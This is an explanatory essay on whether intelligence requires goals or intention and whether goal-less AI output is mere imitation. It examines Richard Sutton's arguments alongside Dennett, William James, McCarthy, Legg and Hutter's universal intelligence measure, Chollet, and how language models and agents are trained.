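# Does intelligence require goals or intention, and is AI output without them mere imitation?

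## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego hold that the growing autonomy of AI systems does not make them more intelligent, according to Erika Johnson's description of their *Nature* Comment for the university.

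The two positions are less directly opposed than they sound, because a system can have a goal that somebody else gave it. Sutton talks about goals, the San Diego group about autonomy, and other writers about intention, agency or understanding. These different terms are used to make two claims. The first is that intelligence requires goals or intention. The second is that whatever a system produces without them is mere imitation, meaning output that resembles intelligent work only because it reproduces the form of work done by others. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

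Most of the current debate is about language models. These are neural networks (large sets of adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by nerve cells) that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions, reason and act. The philosophical terms used in the debate are older than these models, and many come from work on animals and simple machines.

### Goals, intentions and intentionality

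A thermostat is about the simplest device that people describe as having a goal. Whether the room cools because someone opened a window or because night fell, the thermostat turns the boiler on until the room is warm. This is goal-directed behaviour, which keeps tending toward one outcome when starting points and obstacles change. A bacterium that swims toward water with more oxygen shows it too. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes two marks of such behaviour from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Plasticity means that the system can reach the outcome by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it corrects for disturbances on the way.

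These marks are less precise than they seem. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Okasha doubts that any definition based on behaviour alone can exclude the marble and still allow for goals that a system never reaches, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up. People readily see purpose in things, and "goal-directed" things may seem to belong together partly because of that habit. Okasha thinks it is more promising to look inside the system for a state that represents the outcome.

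A represented goal is an outcome that the system itself encodes and uses to choose what it does. In the simplest case, the system compares that outcome with the current situation and acts to reduce the difference. A rat that presses a lever for food may work this way, or it may press out of habit. Experimenters tell the two apart by outcome devaluation, which makes the food unattractive and then checks whether the rat presses less. A thermostat is harder to classify because its dial does encode a temperature, in a sense. But Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that the explanation about keeping the room near 68 degrees can be replaced by a rule about a switch that closes at 66 and opens at 70, with no reference to 68 degrees as a goal. No rule that short would cover a rat that stops pressing once the food has made it ill.

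Goals also differ in where they come from. A system's own goal arises from the system itself, while an assigned goal is set by a designer, trainer or user. A householder assigns a goal to a thermostat by setting it, and a person assigns one to a chatbot by asking for the cheapest route to Lisbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a view on which bacteria have a goal of their own, to go on existing, without mentally representing it. The view draws on the idea of autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually makes and maintains itself. A chatbot, by contrast, might conceivably represent a goal that is entirely assigned. People who say that AI "has no goals" sometimes mean that it represents none and sometimes that it has none of its own, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

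An intention is a commitment to a plan of action that guides later choices, which makes it more than a goal. Someone can rationally want to spend the first week of June in Lisbon and also want to spend it in Oslo, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that one cannot be in two cities at once. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, uses this demand for consistency to separate intentions from ordinary desires. Intentions also settle choices that desires leave open. A traveller who finds Lisbon and Oslo equally appealing can simply decide on Lisbon, and that decision rules out dinner at home that week and raises new questions about flights. A rat could represent goals without forming intentions of this kind.

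Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals, and it comes in kinds and degrees. Philosophers have tended to use human intentional action as the model for all agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that this makes it difficult to describe simpler forms in positive terms. A bacterium, for example, is then described only by how it falls short of a person.

The term most likely to mislead is "intentionality". Philosophers use it to mean being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention, which is only one of the states that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and fears. A passage in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) still mixes up the two words. It discusses how light from the sky directs a dung beetle and concludes that goal-directedness "requires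 no intentionality", but the question there is whether anything involved has intentions or desires. The difference matters for chatbots because a chatbot's sentence "the museum closes on Mondays" might be about a museum even if the chatbot had no intention in producing it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction when it says that a theory on which a chatbot's words refer to things would not show that the chatbot makes them refer intentionally.

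### The intentional stance

One influential way to decide whether a system has beliefs and goals is to ask how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three methods of prediction. The physical stance uses a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. This works on people nearly all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. Dennett adds that it works on chess computers, and even on a thermostat, which turns the boiler off once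 it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

Dennett holds that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions about something, there is nothing more to its being a believer. He considers the objection that the stance works on everything, even the lectern in a lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already predict this without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

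That is less permissive than it sounds. If the thermostat's mechanism were connected to a water tank or a train, it would regulate that instead, so its "beliefs" are barely about heat. If it had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the means to buy its own fuel, the same mechanism would be much harder to fit to any other job, and there would be a better case that its inner states are about the room it heats.

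List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts the intentional stance as a way to detect beliefs and desires, but not as a definition of having them. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but the ability does not consist in holding one. For List, a desire is a real state of the system that represents some target. If Dennett is right, a chatbot has the goals people attribute to it whenever those goals let them predict its behaviour richly and reliably, whereas if List is right, such predictions only make it probable that the chatbot has them. Okasha adds that no experiment on behaviour can distinguish a system with real goals from one that behaves in every respect as if it had them.

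### The argument in four steps

The usual case against machine intelligence runs as follows.

1. Intelligence requires a goal or an intention.
2. AI systems have neither.
3. So AI systems are not intelligent.
4. So what they produce only imitates intelligence.

The third step follows from the first two only if "goal" keeps one meaning throughout, and its meaning often shifts. If goal-directed behaviour is enough, the first step is easy to accept, but the second is hard to defend, since even a thermostat qualifies. If the word means a goal of the system's own, the second step looks stronger, but the first is contested. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) rejects the first step in that sense. On its account, intelligence does need motivation, which involves knowing a present state and a desired one, but the ability to create new goals is specific to human intelligence,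 so an algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent.

Replacing "goal" with "intention" makes the first step still more demanding and would probably exclude the rat. The requirement also cannot sensibly apply to each separate thought, because a person who had to intend a thought before thinking it would already need to have the thought. The entry on agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this puzzle and a reply by the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argues that people intend to settle a question without intending the particular answer in advance. The traveller intends to find a way to Lisbon but does not intend beforehand to have the idea of the night train. Any reasonable demand for intention therefore has to concern the task rather than each piece of the output.

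"Requires" can mean that goals are part of what intelligence is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. It can mean that nothing becomes intelligent without pursuing goals in the process. Or it can mean only that observers need to see something pursue goals before they have good grounds for calling it intelligent.

A claim about how intelligence develops is easy to mistake for a claim about what intelligence is. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that a body is probably necessary to create generally intelligent agents, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. One could argue the same about goals, since the animals that people call intelligent pursued goals while they learned. But even if intelligence always requires goals to develop, it does not follow that the finished system must have goals, or that the goals involved in its development must be its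 own. A language model learns from text written by people who had goals, and that may be enough.

The claim that goals are evidence of intelligence is weaker still. A rat cannot answer questions, so its flexible pursuit of food is some of the best evidence of its intelligence. A chatbot can provide other evidence, such as the solution to an equation. If it does not pursue goals, that proves little about its intelligence, just as lacking a licence does not prove that someone cannot drive.

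### How developers make a current AI system

The claim that AI systems have no goals covers several kinds of system at once, because developers build them in stages.

Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The training program feeds the network a passage from a huge collection of writing, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text. If given a request for a trip plan, a base model may write the plan, or it may write three more requests, since a page of such requests is also a likely text.

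Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and, after that, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely. Here the action is producing an answer, and the reward is the score that a grading procedure gives it. The score may reflect people's preferences, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. An automatic check of this kind rewards an answer for its result, even if the answer resembles nothing a person wrote.

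A model can use tools when a controlling program runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search for trains, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers call such a system an agent, and they also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks of this kind.

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that a base model has no goals that arise from within it, that a chat model shows goal-shaped behaviour imposed by its later training and its prompts, and that an agent with tools, memory and a planning loop is closer to something that pursues goals autonomously. Sutton denies that predicting text is a goal, but he conceded to Patel that models working on mathematics are "in some way given" the goal of finding a proof. The claim that AI has no goals may therefore well be true of a base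 model but false of an agent built on it.

The systems most people use in late 2026 have gone through the later stages. Johnson reported that the San Diego group already credited leading models with gold-medal olympiad performance and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Since then, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

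### From "not intelligent" to "imitation"

Even if AI systems lack goals and are therefore not intelligent, it does not follow that their output is imitation. A thermostat is not intelligent on most accounts, but the room it heats is really warm. The fourth step requires the further premise that an unintelligent system can produce something resembling intelligent work only by copying the form of others' work.

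Some people may treat this premise as true by definition and call any intelligent-looking output "imitation" if its source is unintelligent. In that case the fourth step only restates the third and adds no information about the output itself, such as whether a proof is correct or new. As a factual claim, the premise is somewhat plausible for a base model, which is trained only to match human text. It is less plausible for an answer that a model found through reinforcement learning with an automatic check, which doesn't reward resemblance to human work. But that training starts from a base model, so it is hard to tell what the model took from human text and what it found by trial and error.

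Someone who has goals can also produce mere imitation. A traveller who copies an itinerary from a guidebook, day for day, has goals and intentions, but the itinerary is still a copy. It is a copy because of how it was produced, and researchers can investigate that without first deciding whether the copier had a goal.

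## Definitions of intelligence and whose goals they refer to

Many definitions of intelligence, from nineteenth-century psychology to mathematical work on AI, mention goals. People who hold that intelligence requires goals can cite these definitions, but a definition can mention a goal without requiring the system to have one. The goal may belong to the system, its maker or an examiner who scores it, or it may only be an observer's way of describing what the system does.

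### Fixed ends and varying means

The American psychologist William James opened *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing things that merely move with things that pursue an end. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card and never go round it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs the wall. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it finds the rim and gets out. Romeo and the frog change their path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path wherever it leads. James concludes that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

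James uses this mark, a sign that observers can go by, to decide which actions belong in a book on psychology. He also writes that in an intelligent agent, the idea of an end that does not yet exist helps to determine what the agent does. This idea is a represented goal, and the changing path is the evidence for it.

It can be hard to tell from behavior whether an animal is pursuing an end. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot has been amputated, it often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, inferred that even the first movement had a purpose. They argued that a mere mechanism would not switch legs, just as the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty. James reports their reasoning but declines to say whether it is sound. The spinal cord might equally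 contain a second reflex that takes over when the irritation continues. In that case the frog would vary its means without any idea of the end, and only tests with further obstacles could distinguish the two explanations.

James was thinking of organisms that pursue their own ends. *Introduction to William James*, from Indiana University Press, describes his view that the mind serves ends set by the organism's interests. But his test doesn't depend on where an end came from. A dog that gets around a locked gate to fetch its owner's newspaper passes, just as the frog does.

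The next influential account came from engineering. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to make purpose scientifically respectable by explaining it as negative feedback, in which a system's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an unsuccessful device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

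Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast a clock with a torpedo that seeks its target. Somebody designed the clock for a purpose, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition. They call the torpedo's behaviour "intrinsically purposeful" because signals from the target steer it. The contrast distinguishes being built for a purpose from steering oneself toward an outcome. Steering itself toward a target does not make the goal the torpedo's own, because a navy chose the target.

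The 1943 paper defines purpose, not intelligence. It calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as" directed to a goal, and admits that this is vague. It defends the definition by arguing that purpose in voluntary movement is a physiological fact. Someone who picks up a glass of water chooses that outcome, not the individual muscle movements. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, much as a machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target by a growing margin.

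That comparison is good evidence that bodies use feedback, but purpose cannot consist of feedback alone. The same paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but it also allows for purposeful behaviour without feedback while the behaviour is under way. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement. If the strike has a purpose, something in the snake must have set that purpose before the strike began.

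### The ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The definition appears in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an article for lay readers that he first released in the 1990s, and AI researchers still quote it. The computational part excludes advantages such as strength, money and height. It includes a short person's idea of fetching a chair to reach a jar on a high shelf, but not a tall person's ability to reach the jar unaided.

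The word "ability" in McCarthy's definition matters as much as the word "goals". A locksmith keeps the ability to open locks on a day off, and on working days mostly opens them because other people want them open. Read literally, the definition would count something as intelligent if it could achieve whatever goals people gave it, even if it had none of its own. McCarthy does not discuss this case. He does say that whether a machine is intelligent is not a yes-or-no question, because intelligence involves many mechanisms and computers have only some of them. He calls a program that performs impressively with those mechanisms "somewhat intelligent".

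The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Some of the definitions they quote are stricter about the goal. For the psychologist Robert Sternberg, intelligence is skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your own life, which seems to require that the goals be your own. James Drever wrote in 1952 that intelligence is present wherever an individual is aware, however dimly, that its behaviour bears on an objective, which suggests that the individual must represent the goal. Legg and Hutter keep the idea of success that these definitions share but omit the conditions on which they differ, so their definition is weak evidence that experts agree intelligence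 requires goals of one's own.

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense." They include goals in their definition because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This reason concerns evidence, and it is weaker when someone else can supply the objective, as a chatbot's user does.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

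Legg and Hutter express their definition mathematically, using an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. An agent that notices a bias in the coins will change its guess. The agent learns what counts as success from the reward, without needing language, as a dog does from treats.

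The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, treated purely as a rule. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, also a rule, which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
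- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, for example, because a short loop can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments that a computer program could describe and that respect the limit on reward.
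- Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside. The formula is still precise enough to show exactly where the goal enters the definition.

Suppose that only two environments exist, one with a complexity of one bit and the other with a complexity of two, so that their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. One system is a fixed table of responses, which lists an action for each observation and never changes. The other is a planner, which encodes the outcome it is after, predicts where each action would lead and chooses accordingly. Suppose they earn these rewards:

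| Environment | Weight | Fixed table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More complex | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Υ | | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The table's score is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.50, and the planner's is 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.45. By this measure the table is more intelligent, although it encodes no outcome and only the planner uses a goal to decide anything. Each environment's rewards define the goal used in scoring, and the formula does not depend on how π arrives at its actions.

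Legg and Hutter intend this generality. They remark that π could be an algorithm that prints the digits of the square root of e, whose output would not depend on rewards but which would still have a score. A base model fits the description of π rather well, with tokens as its actions. One could in principle score it without settling whether it has goals.

One could object that the example has too few environments. A small fixed table can do well in one environment by chance, but not in many. If we add a third environment with weight 1/8, in which the table again earns 0.2 and the planner 0.6, they tie at 0.525. A fourth with weight 1/16 puts the planner ahead, by 0.5625 to 0.5375. Legg and Hutter expect real specialized systems to score poorly for the same reason. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score because it can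 only play chess. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher.

A bigger table would need an entry for every possible history to respond well to whatever happens. If each turn can bring any of ten observations, there are 10^20 possible histories after twenty turns. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind, with a stored answer for every possible conversation, to argue that something could converse like a person without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table would be intelligent if it performed well across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it worked.

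Nobody can build Block's table, so any real system with a high score must work out much of its behaviour instead of looking it up. That gives some support to the idea that intelligence needs represented goals. Another of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times the reward for resting. A program that considers only the next reward will normally stay at the bottom, while one that estimates the next two rewards will climb. Across many such environments, systems that look ahead to valued outcomes should do better, and looking ahead in this way is at least close to representing a goal. But this is a prediction about how successful systems will work, which researchers can test, and it does not make represented goals part of the definition of "intelligence".

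The example also doesn't support requiring an agent to have its own goals. Legg and Hutter concede that rewards don't come from the universe, and that humans interpret events as good or bad internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observed the environment and rewarded the agent. They leave the goal system inside the environment because that is simpler, and because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum. An agent's Υ would be the same whether its rewards came from a trainer or from its own body, as long as the rewards themselves were the same.

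### Learning, breadth and depth

Other definitions do not mention goals. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they were not told about in advance, the one that ends up with greater skill is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. Chollet also accounts for how difficult it is to generalise from what the system already knows to the new tasks.

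If one program masters a new card game after fifty hands and another needs five million, the first is more intelligent on this account, provided that they began with similar knowledge. Measuring their skill requires a goal, but neither program has to want to play, because the rules of the game define what counts as winning.

Chollet's definition leads to a different conclusion about Block's table. Whoever built the table had to put in every answer beforehand, so its skill comes entirely from built-in knowledge, which counts for almost nothing under this definition. Most people share the intuition that the table is not intelligent. Chollet's account explains this intuition by the fact that the table never learned anything, without mentioning goals, even though the intuition might seem to be about them.

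Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. They argue that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But this argument is about computing resources, and Chollet is mainly concerned with experience and prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter's own measure favours agents that learn quickly from what they observe, so the two definitions are closer than they first appear.

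Learning may not be the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The AI researcher Pei Wang takes a position close to Chollet's in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which looks at how a system's behaviour changes as its experience grows. Wang observes that conventional computers already solve many problems better than any human but still do not strike us as intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, would give success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people use the word "intelligence" that way when they talk about animals and human experts. For example, a retired surgeon's knowledge is still impressive even if they now learn new skills slowly.

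This disagreement affects the verdict on language models. They are trained on far more text than any person could read, which counts against them if intelligence is efficiency in learning. If intelligence is what a system can do once it has learned, only the results matter. Someone could reach either verdict without asking whether the model has goals.

Recent definitions of general intelligence mostly concern results, specifically breadth (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and depth (how well it handles each). An older statement by 52 experts, quoted by Legg and Hutter, similarly describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Planning requires a goal, but the goal can be someone else's, as when a travel agent plans a client's holiday. The San Diego group's *Nature* Comment, quoted in Daily Nous, concludes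 that "by reasonable standards" some AI systems are already generally intelligent.

Someone who thinks goals are essential can answer that such a list of abilities leaves out the most important item. But it is hard to say what a system with every ability on the list and no goal of its own would fail to do. If it would fail at some task, perhaps a long project during which nobody tells it what to do next, then it lacks an ability that a good enough list would include. If it would not fail at anything, the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "intelligence".

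### Sutton's observer

All the goal-based definitions assume that we can tell when something has a goal. In a short essay, *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition and asks what it means to have a goal. He answers that a goal lies in the relationship between a system and an observer, and is "not really a property of the system itself". A system has a goal, for a given observer, if that observer can predict or control it more usefully by thinking about its outcomes than by thinking about its mechanism.

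In Sutton's view, whether a system has a goal depends on who is trying to understand it. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the house at a steady temperature for a householder, who does best to think of it that way, but not for a repairer, who needs to think about its parts. Similarly, a weak chess player understands a chess program best as trying to checkmate, while the person who wrote it may do better by remembering how it works, at least if it does not search very deeply. Sutton credits the idea to Dennett's intentional stance.

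If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and goals depend on the observer, then intelligence depends on the observer too. A frog would then seem to lose intelligence as physiologists learned more about its nerves, even though the frog hadn't changed. The word "usefully" limits this problem, because even a complete wiring diagram might be a poor way to predict where a trapped frog will swim, while assuming that it will swim toward the air would still work well. The goal disappears only when the mechanism is simple enough to use for prediction in practice, as it is with a thermostat.

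A language model's mechanism is far more complicated than that. Its developers can inspect every number in the network, but they cannot work out its answers from those numbers by hand. A user who asks for the cheapest route to Lisbon can predict the reply much better by assuming that the model will look for a cheap route. By the standard of the 2016 essay, a chat model therefore has goals from its users' point of view, and probably from its developers' too. Yet Sutton denied in the interview with Patel that language models have goals in any substantial sense.

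Sutton does not seem to have abandoned the earlier view in between, since he repeated it in a 2020 journal commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. One way to reconcile the two is to emphasize McCarthy's phrase "in the world". A base model continues whatever text it receives. An observer can usefully expect the continuation to be plausible, but gains little by supposing that the model is working toward some further outcome and will try another route if the first one fails. In a 2001 essay, Sutton had already borrowed James's bubble and frog and called this kind of persistence, varying the means to a fixed end, the heart of purpose. On this reading, his denial is plausible for a base model but much less so for an agent that writes a program, tests it and rewrites it until it passes.

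Sutton may also have been objecting to how language models learn. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. A robot that recognises chairs by their appearance depends on people to correct its mistakes, whereas one that can try to sit down can check for itself. A model that learns only from a fixed collection of text also depends on people for correction. This is a serious criticism of the model's lack of feedback, and it would apply even if observers found it useful to describe the model as having goals.

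Neither reading requires a system to have its own goals. Sutton's list of principles for AI describes all goals as the maximisation of a reward that is "externally received", so he accepts goals that come from outside the system. The later denial, if read as a claim about the models themselves, is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 essay, because on that account whether a language model has a goal depends on who is trying to predict it.

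## The argument that a system without goals only imitates

Sutton denied that language models have goals as part of a longer argument, which he put to Patel in September 2025. The argument uses the idea of knowledge to connect the claim that intelligence requires goals with the claim that a system without goals only imitates.

Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a useful start, because a model that has learned how people approach problems will get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Patel called this start a prior, meaning an initial belief that later evidence can correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be an early guess at some truth, and that a language model has no truth to guess at.

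1. If a system has no goal, there is no right thing for it to say.
2. If there is no right thing to say, there is no ground truth, meaning nothing against which to check what the system says.
3. Without ground truth there is no knowledge, only the ability to predict what a person would say.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a system can test what people have told it. A chess novice who has read that the queen should come out early can try it, lose a few games and drop the idea. In Sutton's view, a base model that has read the same advice learns only that people give it.

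### True answers and useful answers

Many statements are right or wrong regardless of what the speaker wants. A printed timetable has no goals, but if it lists the Lisbon train at 14:05 and the train leaves at 13:50, the timetable is wrong. Sutton's first step is more plausible as a claim about actions. Whether it is right to mention the train rather than the weather depends on what the speaker is trying to do or what the listener needs. "The right thing to say" can therefore mean a true statement or a useful one, and only usefulness depends on a goal.

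The step from "no right thing to say" to "no ground truth" needs the other meaning. Anyone can check a claim about the train by going to the platform, whether or not the source of the claim had a goal. Sutton gave Patel a similar example, an "even simpler case" in which a system predicts what will happen next in the world and then sees what happens. Later in the interview he said that such a model of the world is "not learned from reward". So by his own account, predictions can have ground truth without a goal.

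The argument is stronger if it starts from feedback, as Sutton's 2001 essay on verification did. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, a base model reduces its prediction error by repeating it. That is a good reason to suspect imitation, but a student whose only goal is to match a mistaken teacher's answers would also repeat the teacher's mistakes, so having a goal is not enough to prevent imitation.

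Patel objected that a system could hardly emulate trillions of tokens without building a model of the world. Sutton answered that people have a model of the world, and that mimicking people is not the same as having one. But predicting what people write overlaps with predicting what happens more than this suggests, because much writing records events, as in laboratory notes, match reports and repair logs. A system that predicts the next line of an accurate repair log also predicts what happened when the mechanic changed the fuse. Sutton's criticism applies in full where writers are wrong or dishonest, or where nobody writes down what happened.

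The two men also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton accepted that the model would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not change in response. Patel then described a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, notices that it is failing and starts again. That model changes its approach in response to a result, but the change lasts only as long as the text it is working on, and the network's weights stay the same.

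### Whether predicting text is a goal

When Sutton asked what goal a language model could have, Patel answered that its goal was to predict the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton said. "It doesn't change the world." He argued that a model's predictions do not influence the tokens it receives.

A weather forecaster cannot influence the weather either, but can still have the goal of forecasting it correctly. The forecaster pursues that goal by, for example, sending up a balloon or checking a second instrument when the first one fails. A base model in training does nothing comparable. Its developers have the goal of accurate prediction, and their training program makes all the adjustments to the network. This is a better reason for Sutton's conclusion than the one he gave.

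Sutton described tokens to Patel in two ways within about a minute. He first said that the next token is what the model should say, or "what the actions should be", and then that tokens "come at you". The second description fits basic training, when the tokens come from existing text, so there is a correct answer to compare with but nothing for the model to influence. The first fits use, when the model writes the tokens itself and can influence a user, who may book the train it recommends. But usually nothing corrects the network if that train doesn't exist.

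Reinforcement learning combines influence and correction, because the model is changed by the scores its own answers receive. Patel raised this case, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said that mathematics is different because it resembles standard planning, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

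He explained the difference more fully in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. "In math, we know what the operators are," he said, meaning the permitted moves from one state of a proof to the next. Lean, a program that checks proofs, can determine what each move leads to, but nobody can list how customers will react to a late delivery.

That is a real difference, but it concerns how hard it is to learn the consequences of actions. A salesperson who predicts customers badly still has the goal of selling. Once Sutton allows that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, his three steps no longer apply to that model at that task, because a valid proof is the right thing to write and the checker provides the ground truth. Software is less clear-cut, because a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer wanted.

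The model did not choose the goal of finding a proof, but Sutton also accepts goals that come from outside. "The reward function is arbitrary," he told Patel. For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. He would also reward a system for coming to understand its environment better, which he called a kind of intrinsic motivation.

### What Sutton said in 2026

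Sutton held the same position in 2026 but put more emphasis on learning. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May, he said that an intelligent agent must be able to tell itself that it is doing well and must set problems for itself, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy and described the questions the baby seemed to be exploring, such as whether a toy would make its sound again. Sutton considers this kind of play a core part of intelligence.

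Sutton's proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), would generate its own smaller problems in pursuit of reward. This requires the system to have some goals of its own, but only intermediate ones. A designer can still choose the reward, but the agent has to find the steps toward it because nobody could list them all in advance. Software agents already do a little of this. An agent asked to fix a bug may decide to reproduce it first and then find which recent change caused it. The baby, however, was playing without having been given a task. Sutton acknowledged that he had no large-scale example of OaK.

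In July Sutton repeated the argument about goals at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to a Chinese text of the speech, *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能（超冷静发言）*, published by 经济学家圈 (2026), he said that language models receive no reward, so they cannot tell good behaviour from bad, and that they are very limited because they have no goals. He added that the approach cannot generate new knowledge. This describes a model trained only to predict text. By then, developers were routinely training models with rewards as well, and AI has since produced proofs that no human had found. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), a news report of the same speech, names AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics, among the evidence that learning from experience works. If so, the distinction that matters to Sutton is between ways of training AI, and some systems are already trained in the way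 he favours.

Sutton conceded more in the podcast, which he recorded after leaving the company Keen. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported the move in July. He had told Patel that having a goal was the essence of intelligence, but in the podcast he called it a "central part of intelligence". He also praised language models as a scientific breakthrough in the skilful use of language, and put that skill at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though he may have meant the figure loosely. If a system without goals can have a quarter of intelligence, goals are not necessary for all of it, and such a system is more than what he had described to Patel as "just a behaving system".

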